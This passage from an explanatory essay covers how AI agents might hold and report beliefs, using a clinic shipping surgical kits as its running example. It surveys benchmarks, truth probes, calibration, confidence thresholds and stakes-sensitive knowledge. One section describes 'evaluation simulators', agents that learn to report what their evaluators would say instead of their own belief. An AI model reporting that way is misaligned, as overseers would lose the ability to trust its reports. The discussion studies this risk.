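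*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested this explanation on ten open-weight models, including four Qwen 3.5 models from 2026. It used KaBLE's sentences but replaced "believe" with 18 different expressions. If a model takes the question to be about truth, it should tend to say "yes" when the user's attitude to the claim is right and "no" when it is wrong. The averages fit this pattern. Accuracy was 28 points higher on true claims than on false ones with "I believe", and 49 points higher with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", where the user is right if the claim is false, accuracy was 14 points lower on true claims than on false ones.

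The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In one case, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B objected that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and concluded that the answer was "no". In about 43% of the reasoning that Nguyen and Salim sampled, the models checked the facts in this way. On false claims, such reasoning led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the other reasoning.

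That is only a correlation, so they also varied the instructions. For four common expressions of belief, adding a line that said the job was not fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%. A line requiring a fact check lowered it to 37%. Both lines included a reminder that the question was about the user's stated belief, so the reminder cannot explain the difference. With "I believe", the largest Qwen model's accuracy rose from 33% to 96% when it was told not to check facts.

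This largely supports the objection. Most of these models can keep a user's belief apart from the facts, but some don't by default. The default still matters to the clinic, because an agent that answers the wrong question about the nurse's message may also store the wrong thing. A line in its standing instructions may prevent this, although Nguyen and Salim tested only single questions and no closed models.

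*Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results for closed models on a related test, a partial rerun of the 2023 benchmark FANToM. In a FANToM conversation, someone might leave, miss a piece of news and come back. The model has to work out what each person believes and who knows the news. GPT-5.5 answered every question about a conversation correctly in 67.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% for people and 12.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI has since released stronger models. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as Elena, who had already heard his story. The model concluded that Collin thought Nina knew the story, and the benchmark marked this wrong.

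### What models make of "know"

Knowledge requires truth, so if James knows that Mary knows that p, it follows logically that p is true. Dolan reports that models sometimes reasoned this way on KaBLE and at other times dismissed James's and Mary's knowledge as irrelevant. When a user claimed to *know* something false, models rarely pointed out that false claims can't be known.

Suzgun and colleagues also found that models confirmed true sentences more often when the speaker introduced them with "I know" (92.1%) than without such a cue (85.7%). This might mean that the models grasp that knowledge implies truth, but a model that simply defers to confident speakers would show the same difference. False sentences introduced with "I know" would reveal such deference, but KaBLE defines no correct answer for them.

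*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, reports that the word "thinks" makes both models and people more likely to attribute a false belief to someone.

A sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is a harder test. It could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something normally presents the speaker as believing it. This is Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models 200 sentences of this form. Overall, the models rated them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 points with reasoning switched on and by 40 without it. For ordinary sentences, the increases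 were 6 and 15 points. So for most of the models, acceptance depended partly on whether the speaker was vouching for the claim.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models worked this out by thinking about the speaker. They asked which sentences someone in a given state of mind could say and, separately, which states of mind someone who said a given sentence could be in. The answers did not match. When a woman had evidence for p but still believed not-p, the models answered that she could assert only not-p. But when they were given "p, but I don't believe that", they answered that she might have said it. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were recalling a rule about such sentences. The mismatch is better evidence for this than the mentions of Moore, since a philosopher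 who fully understood the paradox would probably mention him too.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could use all these words correctly and still have no internal signal of what it can recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. A model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, or equivalently as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a sentiment.

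They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model got at least two facts about an item right, they counted the item as known, and if it got them all wrong, as unknown. They scored each direction by

s = f_known − f_unknown

where each f is the share of those items for which the direction was active. To find a general signal, they chose the direction whose *lowest* score across the four types of item was highest. It was active for LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. With the subtraction reversed, the same method found a direction that was active for invented items, such as a player called Wilson Brown and a film called *20 Angry Men*.

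To see whether the model used these signals, Ferrando and colleagues changed its internal state x while it was answering, by adding a multiple of a direction d:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the "unknown" direction to the smallest model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

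Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the model refuses by default, and "known entity" features suppress the refusal. These features can wrongly suppress it when the model recognises a name but cannot answer the question. A review of Anthropic's paper gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher whose name might be enough to stop the model from refusing.

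The signal therefore tracks familiarity rather than truth. When asked in Arabic where the Eiffel Tower is, Gemma 2 2B confidently answers Dubai, and *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the steering works on this mistake too. At the clinic, the maker of batch 7 may be well known, but the agent can't tell from that whether the batch is sterile.

A model that has such a signal may still be unable to report it. A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy, and to do better the model would need some access to its own internal state. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, injected "thoughts" into models' networks. The models could at least sometimes detect and describe them. This suggests that they have some access, but noticing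 an injected thought is different from noticing that one's memory of a fact is weak. Ferrando and colleagues also caution that the signal they found may be specific to recalling facts and does not imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

### Truth probes

If a model's own reports are unreliable, researchers can try to read its beliefs from its internal state. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier for this purpose. Researchers give the model statements that they have labelled true or false, and record its internal state x for each one. They then choose numbers w and b so that

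P(true) = σ(w·x + b)

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a version in 2022 that needs no labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, as they should for "batch 7 is sterile" and "batch 7 is not sterile".

If a probe works on new statements, the model's internal state must carry information that correlates with truth, at least for statements of that type. But the model may not use this information when it answers. Steering experiments like those of Ferrando and colleagues provide better evidence of use, because researchers change the internal state and observe what the model does. The probe may also be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as how often people make the claim. Benjamin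 Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in 2023 that some probes trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not".

Even a perfect probe would reveal only what the model believes. If the model believes that batch 7 is sterile because of a forged certificate, the probe will detect that belief whether or not the batch is sterile.

### Training a model to report its beliefs

Developers could instead train a model to report its beliefs honestly, but this is difficult because they would also want honest answers about things they cannot check. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues called this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

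They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the answer that the agent itself considers most probable. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o)

where Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities and o for what it has observed. An agent that believes a forged certificate and reports that the batch is sterile is being honest, even if the batch is contaminated.

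Suppose the clinic trains an agent to say whether batches are sterile, and rewards it when its answer matches the laboratory's. During training, the laboratory is always right. The agent might learn either to give its own best guess about the batch or to predict what the laboratory will say, and both would earn full reward. The difference would appear only later, for example when the incubator breaks and the laboratory passes contaminated batches. An honest agent with other evidence of contamination would report it, while an agent that predicts the laboratory's answer would still say "sterile". Friedl and colleagues call this second kind of agent an *evaluation simulator*. In their own example, an agent learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels, and later meets bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

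The main theorem covers evaluators that make no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. If the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce an evaluation simulator. A second theorem covers evaluators that do make mistakes in training. If the agent can learn to predict these mistakes, every fully capable agent will be an evaluation simulator, because honest answers would sometimes reduce its reward.

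The proofs assume that the agent acts optimally no matter how circumstances change, which no real system does. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. These two assumptions make honesty easier to define and probably easier to achieve, so dropping them is unlikely to help.

The assumption that training favours neither agent matters more. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, though it is unclear whether they favour honest reporting. The theorem also does not show how likely an evaluation simulator is.

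The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using these to provide feedback. But a truth probe trained on labelled statements has a similar problem, because "true" and "what the labeller would call true" fit the labels equally well. The clinic could reduce the risk by including cases in which a second laboratory had caught the first one's mistakes, and rewarding the corrected answer. The agent could still learn to repeat any mistake that both laboratories make.

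## Setting a fixed confidence threshold

The clinic's agent will almost never be certain that batch 7 is sterile. If it could mark a belief as known only when it was certain, it would have to recheck nearly everything, so a designer must choose a lower confidence threshold.

The simplest rule fixes a number t and has the agent hold a claim p whenever its credence in p reaches that number:

hold p if and only if cr(p) ≥ t

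The *Lockean thesis* is the view that belief corresponds to a sufficiently high degree of confidence. John Locke proposed the idea, and Richard Foley developed it (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999, *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*).

Philosophers disagree about where to set the threshold. Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, list proposals from 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, to Foley's 0.99. Legal scholars have suggested 0.9 as a reading of "beyond reasonable doubt", although judges tend to convict at about 0.8. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe points out that any value below 1 looks arbitrary, since it is hard to explain why the threshold should be 0.75 and not 0.749. One reply is that the threshold is vague, but a program needs an exact number.

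Kenny Easwaran derives the threshold from a reward ρ for each true belief and a penalty ω for each false one. Believing p at credence c has positive expected value if cρ > (1 − c)ω, or c > ω/(ρ + ω). If the penalty is nine times the reward, the threshold is 0.9. The choice of penalty may still be arbitrary, but a designer can at least base it on how much harm a mistake would do.

### The lottery and the preface

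Suppose the confidence threshold t is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which wins. The agent's credence that ticket 1 loses is 0.999, so it believes that ticket 1 loses. It believes the same about every other ticket. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket wins, but the agent is certain that one does. If t is raised, a larger lottery causes the same problem.

The *preface paradox* can arise without a lottery. An author believes every statement in her book, but writes in the preface that it probably contains mistakes, because she knows that long books usually do. Similarly, suppose the agent's memory contains 100 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so at least one is probably false. With 459 such claims, the agent's credence that at least one is false passes 0.99, so it believes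 every claim and also believes that at least one of them is false.

The standard logics of belief do not allow this, because in them an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs taken together. Foley rejects that principle. On his view, someone can rationally believe p and believe q without believing "p and q", and the author in the preface paradox has made no mistake. This seems right for an agent with a large memory, which would be foolish to assume that its memory has no errors. But the agent still needs to know when it may draw a conclusion from several claims at once.

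### Conclusions from several premises

The probability that at least one of several claims is false can't be greater than the sum of the probabilities that each is false. If each of n premises has a probability of at most e of being false, they are all true with a probability of at least 1 − ne. A conclusion that follows from them is at least that probable. To keep it at t or above, the agent needs 1 − ne ≥ t, or e ≤ (1 − t)/n. It is therefore enough for each premise to reach

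1 − (1 − t)/n

With ten premises and t = 0.95, each premise needs a credence of 0.995. Ten premises at 0.95 would support the conclusion to about 0.60 if they were independent, and possibly only to 0.50 if they were not.

The formula holds whether or not the premises are independent. Assuming independence would barely lower the required confidence, to about 0.9949 for each premise. The formula can be much stricter than necessary when errors tend to occur together, for example when all ten premises come from one laboratory and depend on its reliability.

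An agent that follows this rule has to store each claim's credence as well as the label "known", because a claim at 0.98 can serve as one of two premises but not as one of ten. It also has to count premises back to the claims it started from, because errors build up again if it treats each intermediate conclusion as a fresh premise. In the lottery, the conclusion that no ticket wins rests on 1,000 premises. Each would need a credence of 0.99999 but has only 0.999, so the agent can't draw that conclusion.

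### Why high probability may not be knowledge

Suppose someone holds ticket 1, which has lost the draw, but hasn't heard the result. Their belief that it lost is true and has a probability of 0.999. Most people would still say that the owner doesn't know it lost, and they would say the same if there were a million tickets. Yet the owner could come to know it by reading the winning number in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint more than one number in a million.

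Sensitivity offers an explanation. If ticket 1 had won, its owner would still have believed that it lost, because the odds would have been the same, but the newspaper would probably have printed the right number. However, this explanation also casts doubt on other things people seem to know. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, someone seems to know where their car is parked, even though thieves take a small share of parked cars every day and the owner would still believe the car was there if it had been stolen.

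The clinic could face the same problem. If one batch in 1,000 from this maker is contaminated, the agent has a credence of 0.999 in B, the claim that batch 7 is sterile, before it opens the file. With t = 0.99, it could mark B as known from that credence alone, though its credence would be the same if batch 7 were contaminated. A designer can guard against this by requiring some evidence about the batch itself. The reason is practical as well as philosophical, since a laboratory test can identify a contaminated batch that the maker's average can't.

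### Stable beliefs

Hannes Leitgeb has proposed a rule that avoids the lottery paradox without requiring certainty. On his *stability theory*, an agent holds p only if the probability of p would stay high whatever the agent learned, as long as the new information was compatible with its beliefs:

Pr(p | q) > t for every q that has a probability above 0 and that the agent does not believe to be false

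The agent might learn that the winner was either ticket 1 or another ticket it had not ruled out. Its credence that ticket 1 lost would then fall to one half, so it should not hold that claim. The same goes for every other ticket.

The rule amounts to requiring that the possibilities the agent rules out have a total probability below (1 − t)/t times that of the least probable possibility it keeps open. With a threshold of t = 0.9, that factor is one ninth. The agent believes whatever is true in all the possibilities it keeps open, so its beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them.

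The condition is hard to meet, and whether an agent meets it can depend on details that have nothing to do with the claim. Suppose the agent distinguishes three possibilities: batch 7 is sterile and came from line 1 of the factory (0.60), it is sterile and came from line 2 (0.37), or it is contaminated (0.03). One ninth of 0.37 is about 0.041, which is more than 0.03, so the agent may believe that the batch is sterile. Now suppose it also distinguishes the two shifts on line 2, with probabilities of 0.19 and 0.18. One ninth of 0.18 is 0.02, which is less than 0.03, so the agent has to give up the belief, although the probability of contamination has not changed. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. This is awkward for a designer, because adding a field to a database could force the agent to give up beliefs.

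Douven and Rott measured how demanding the stability rule is by drawing probability distributions at random and counting how often it and the Lockean rule allowed any belief that was less than certain. With t = 0.9 and 1,000 possibilities, the Lockean rule always did, but the stability rule did so for only about 12% of the distributions. With t = 0.99, the stability rule's figure was about 1%. These results suggest that the stability rule comes close to requiring certainty, but they don't predict how often a real agent would be left without beliefs, because a well-informed agent's credences are not random.

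They also tested a rule by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly, under which an agent rules out any possibility much less probable than the most probable one. The rule keeps beliefs consistent, and with 1,000 possibilities it allowed uncertain beliefs in every distribution they drew. However, it can lead an agent to believe something improbable. If one possibility has a probability of 0.1 and 900 others have 0.001 each, an agent with t = 0.9 rules out all 900 and believes the remaining one. For a clinic that ships surgical kits, the Lockean rule with a stricter requirement for chains seems safer than either alternative.

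### Getting a credence from a model

All of these rules take the agent's credence as given. In practice, a designer has to get a confidence score from the model, and a threshold of 0.95 offers little protection if only 80% of claims scored at 0.95 are true.

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite the statistician A. P. Dawid's definition of 1982, which concerns a weather forecaster. Among the days on which the forecaster gives a probability c of rain, it should rain on about a fraction c, and this should hold for every c:

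Pr(correct | confidence = c) = c

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 97% of batches are sterile, an agent that gives every batch a 0.97 probability of being sterile is perfectly calibrated but can't tell sterile batches from contaminated ones. A system can also be calibrated on average but badly overconfident about one supplier's batches.

One of three common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model is to read the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or *tokens*. These can be quite accurate in a base model, which has learned only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated at that stage but less so after reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards preferred answers. For longer answers, the probability belongs to a particular wording, so it may be split between "sterile" and "free of live bacteria",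 making each look doubtful. If the model reasons at length first, the reasoning may determine the answer before the model writes the word that the designer measures. That word will then have a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

Another way is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model, but the number it gives is generated text, and training that rewards confident answers can inflate it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes systematic overconfidence, in which answers that models rate at 0.9 are right far less than 90% of the time.

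A designer can also ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, so the disagreement showed that it was guessing. But agreement doesn't show that an answer is right. When they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The correct answer is 1, so at least five trials gave the same wrong number.

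*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) also compares methods that train a model to decline to answer, prompt it to reconsider, or have several models check each other. None would help much with the forged certificate, because a model that accepts the document as genuine will be confident by every measure.

### Setting the cut-off from past cases

A model's confidence scores may rank claims usefully even if they are badly calibrated. *Conformal* methods, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, use past cases to turn such a ranking into a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate.

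Suppose the clinic has kept 99 of the agent's past claims that proved false, with the confidence score of each. The clinic wants the agent to mark at most 5% of future false claims as known. It sets the cut-off at the fifth-highest of the 99 scores, and the agent marks a new claim as known only if its score is higher.

If the next false claim is of the same kind as the 99, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It scores above the cut-off only if it lands in the top five, so it has at most a 5% chance of being marked as known. In general, for n past false claims and a tolerated rate α, the cut-off is the kth lowest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. With α = 5% and fewer than 19 past false claims, k is greater than n, so there is no cut-off and the agent can't mark anything as known.

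This argument holds even if the scores are uncalibrated. If they are uninformative, the guarantee still holds, but the agent will reject most true claims.

The guarantee limits the share of false claims that the agent accepts, which is different from the share of accepted claims that are false. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 claims and accepts two thirds of the true ones and about 5% of the false ones. If 100 of the claims are false, it will accept 600 true claims and about 5 false ones, so under 1% of the claims it accepts will be false. If 900 are false, it will accept about 67 true claims and 45 false ones, so about 40% of the claims it accepts will be false.

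The guarantee no longer holds when new claims differ from the old ones in ways that affect their scores. A dealer who starts forging certificates can raise the scores of false claims above anything in the clinic's records. Updating the model may change all the scores. The clinic may also have labelled its past cases wrongly, for example if it relied on the laboratory while the incubator was broken. Even when the guarantee holds, the 5% is an average over all suppliers, so the rate for one dishonest dealer could be far higher. The clinic could set a separate cut-off for each supplier, but it would need enough past mistakes from each.

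### Why models guess

A threshold is useful only if the agent declines to answer when its confidence falls below it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because of how developers train and test them.

Part of the problem arises before any testing, because a base model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that it could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a calibrated base model will get at least about 20% wrong. A program can still avoid such errors by answering only questions whose answers it can look up and otherwise saying "I don't know".

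Most tests discourage models from answering "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine scored answers this way.

They propose that each question state a target t and the following scores: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect

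c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if c is above t. This is Easwaran's threshold again, with a reward of 1 and a penalty of t/(1 − t). The last column shows what a model that is 80% sure can expect if it answers:

| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
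| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 |

Testers can vary t and see whether the model declines more questions as the penalty rises, and whether its remaining answers are right often enough. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. An advantage is that the model never has to state a probability. But a model that wrongly puts its chance of being right at 95% will still answer when t = 0.9, so the scoring rule removes a reason to guess but does not correct overconfidence.

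Stating the confidence target makes a low score easier to interpret. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4 to products that answer questions from a collection of documents, but does not tell the products about it. This measures how they behave as sold. A product that scores badly may have inaccurate confidence estimates, or it may have accurate ones and follow a different rule about when to answer.

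Some leaderboards now give models credit for declining to answer. The October 2026 version of the Intelligence Index, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), gives a weight of 5% to avoiding wrong answers on the firm's knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, and 10% to accuracy on the same test.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall, without searching, about subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it is

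wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes right answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were false.

The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists for the current version is 4%, for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

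A model can have a low hallucination rate with very little knowledge, since one that declined every question would score 0%. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places second. Fable 5.2's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because those wrong answers make up 12 of every 21 questions it fails to answer correctly. When it does answer, it is right about 87% of the time.

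Models have improved a great deal on this test. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The firm has since made the test harder by removing questions that most models could answer, so models probably make fewer mistakes in everyday use than on the test.

The net score still rewards a good deal of guessing. A wrong answer loses 1 point, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, as it would with t = 0.9, Fable 5.2's answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, less than it would get by declining every question. It might well have declined more often under that penalty. An agent at the clinic could also query the laboratory before answering, which the test doesn't allow.

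## Thresholds that depend on what is at stake

A single penalty for wrong answers suits a test in which every question counts the same, but the clinic's agent uses the same claim in decisions with different stakes. Suppose its credence in B, the claim that batch 7 is sterile, is 0.97, and two orders arrive for kits from that batch. A nursing school wants some for students to practise with on dummies, and a hospital wants one for an operation. The evidence for B is the same in both cases, but a contaminated kit would hardly matter to the school and could kill the hospital's patient.

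Let q be the chance that a claim p is false, L the loss if the agent acts on p and p is false, and κ the cost of holding back, for example through delay. If acting on p costs nothing when p is true, the expected loss from acting is qL. The agent should therefore act if

qL < κ

This is the same as requiring a credence above 1 − κ/L. Suppose a delay costs κ = 10 for either order. For the school's order, the loss L is 50, so the agent needs a credence above 0.8 and can ship. For the hospital's order, L is 10,000, so the agent needs a credence above 0.999 and can't ship.

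A large possible loss from acting does not always mean a high threshold, because holding back can also cause a loss. If the patient is already on the table and there is no other kit, holding back might mean a loss of 1,000, and the required credence drops to 0.9. The agent should then ship the kit on evidence that was too weak an hour earlier. Easwaran's threshold also weighs two values, but he attaches them to the belief rather than to the action.

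### Whether stakes affect knowledge

If the agent knows B when the school orders, does it still know B when the hospital does? Philosophers usually discuss this question with a pair of bank cases, retold in *Acquittal from Knowledge Laundering* (Piñeros Glasscock, 2021). Lowry and Hugh each walk past their bank on a Friday with a cheque to deposit. The queue is long, and each remembers that the bank was open last Saturday. Nothing much depends on Lowry's cheque, but Hugh's school will expel him if he doesn't deposit his by Saturday. The bank will in fact be open that day. Many people judge that Lowry knows this and Hugh doesn't, although they have the same evidence.

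*Pragmatic encroachment* is the view that stakes can affect whether someone knows something. Its opponents, the *purists*, think that knowledge depends only on factors connected with truth, such as evidence and reliability. In *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, Fantl and McGrath argue against purism from the principle that someone knows p only if it is rational for them to act as if p. For example, a driver remembers parking legally on a quiet street. She knows that the car is legally parked, in the ordinary sense that doesn't require certainty. Then she hears that the police are about to start ticketing cars there, and it becomes worth going back to check. By the principle, she no longer knows that the car is legally parked, even though her memory is as good as before.

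Fantl and McGrath's evidence for the principle is that people defend what they do by citing what they know. Someone who drives past the grocer's the night before Thanksgiving may explain, "I know we have yams at home." They also argue that if I know we have yams, and that driving home is best if we do, I can work out that driving home is best. If I know that driving home is best, it is surely rational to do it.

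Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, think this gets the explanation backwards. They consider it irrational to sell a lottery ticket for a penny on the grounds that it will lose, because the seller doesn't know that it will. They propose that one should treat p as a reason for acting only if one knows p, and that knowing p is enough when the best choice depends on whether p is true. Their rule covers reasoning as well as choices. Someone offered five dollars for a ticket worth two on average should sell it, but not on the grounds that it will lose. An agent might likewise ship a kit in an emergency because the batch is probably sterile, or because it *is* sterile. Only an agent acting on the first reason would have grounds to tell the surgeon to prepare for an infection.

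The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that people often can't know which option is best, and reasonably decide by weighing chances and possible losses. The expected-loss rule works this way, and it requires a credence in p rather than knowledge of p.

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues against both halves of Hawthorne and Stanley's rule, claiming that knowing something isn't always enough to act on it and isn't always necessary either. In her first example, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and finds that the left kidney is diseased. In the afternoon, with the patient anaesthetised, she stops to read the notes. A student asks whether she already knows which kidney it is, and a nurse replies that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate without checking. In the second example, a traveller relies on an online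 train timetable, unaware that a hacker has replaced it with last season's, which happens to list the same train. She doesn't know when the train leaves, but nobody would say she was wrong to rely on the timetable. Brown concludes that the standard for acting varies while the standard for knowledge stays the same. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, also argues that one may act on something one doesn't know.

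Defenders of encroachment can reply that the surgeon loses her knowledge when she picks up the scalpel, but this kind of reply is less plausible for another of Brown's examples. Liz knows that she was born in England, but it would be irrational for her to accept a bet that pays a tiny fraction of a penny if she was and costs her £3 if she wasn't. Little is at stake, so high stakes can't have destroyed her knowledge. The expected-loss rule explains the case because its threshold depends on the *ratio* of the two costs.

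Weatherson (2024), who thinks that knowledge does depend on a person's interests, answers Brown differently in *Knowledge*. He accepts that people can properly check what they already know. Checking often aims at sensitivity, which most philosophers don't require of knowledge. That is why someone who wonders whether a good kitchen scale has broken should weigh the beans on another scale, even a worse one, rather than on the same scale again. Another reason to check can be a rule, such as always trying the door after locking it. If Weatherson is right, even a defender of encroachment should let the agent recheck a claim it has marked as known.

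### What an agent may assert

Telling a surgeon that batch 7 is sterile is also an action. Timothy Williamson holds that one must assert p only if one knows p. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives some of the evidence. "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any assertion, even though the speaker never mentioned knowing. People also find it odd to state flatly that a lottery ticket will lose, however poor its chances of winning.

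Most rival norms require less than knowledge, for example only that the claim be reasonable to believe. Sanford Goldberg proposes a standard that varies with what speaker and listener can reasonably expect of each other, so it may be weaker or stronger than a knowledge requirement. This standard suits the clinic, but the agent may not know what the listener will do with the claim.

Good calibration does not solve this problem if the wording hides the doubt. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 questions and gets 35 right, but words every answer as "The answer is X". Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet readers who trust the answers will be wrong 30% of the time. He wants the wording to vary with the confidence. The agent could also report its evidence, such as a laboratory having passed the batch on Monday, and let the surgeon decide whether that is enough.

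### Knowing the preconditions

Computer science has a theorem that links action to knowledge without mentioning stakes. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls it the Knowledge of Preconditions principle:

If φ is a necessary condition for agent i to perform α, then K_i φ is also a necessary condition for it.

K_i φ means that agent i knows φ. In his example, a bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers with enough money. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and doesn't pay her. The bank's requirement concerns only the customer's account, but a machine can't follow it without knowing whether the account holds enough money.

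Moses uses "know" in the computer scientists' sense, in which an agent knows whatever its own information guarantees. The theorem covers actions that this information fully determines, which he calls *conscious* actions. If an agent performs such an action without knowing φ, then there is a possible situation in which it has the same information but φ is false. The agent performs the action there too, because its information determines what it does, so φ is not a necessary condition for the action.

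Now suppose the clinic's rule is "ship a surgical kit only if the batch is sterile", with no exceptions. The agent's file looks the same whether or not a seal failed after the laboratory took its samples, so an agent that relies on it to ship a kit will break the rule in some possible situation. The theorem does not cover a language model that chooses its actions partly at random, but such a model can still ship a contaminated kit for the same reason.

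The clinic could instead adopt a rule that the agent can apply with the information it has, such as "ship only if the file contains a laboratory pass", or it could accept some errors and limit the expected loss from them. It could also assume that seals never fail. This would not make the seals more reliable, but the agent would then count as knowing B, because this kind of knowledge depends on which situations the designer treats as possible.

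### Labels written for one use and read for another

Suppose the agent marks B as known while only the school's order is open, and the hospital's order arrives a month later. A purist can keep the label, since the evidence hasn't changed, but the label alone can't permit the agent to ship. A defender of encroachment can say that the label may have become wrong when the hospital placed its order. Fantl and McGrath hold that whatever one knows is well enough supported to justify any action, according to a review of their later book, *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The label would then have to meet the standard of the most demanding action the agent faces. *Pragmatic encroachment and the threshold problem* takes up a further difficulty, that a claim can bear on several stakes at once. With both orders open, the agent would seem not to know B even when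 it deals with the school.

The philosopher John MacFarlane objects that encroachment permits *knowledge laundering*, in which someone gains knowledge merely by passing a claim through another person or through memory. In Piñeros Glasscock's example, Memo walks past his bank with a cheque and, with little at stake, judges that the bank will be open the next day. A friend then calls with an exceptional financial opportunity, for which Memo must deposit the cheque that weekend. If stakes affect knowledge, he no longer knows that the bank will be open. But if memory preserves knowledge, he can regain that knowledge by recalling his earlier conclusion.

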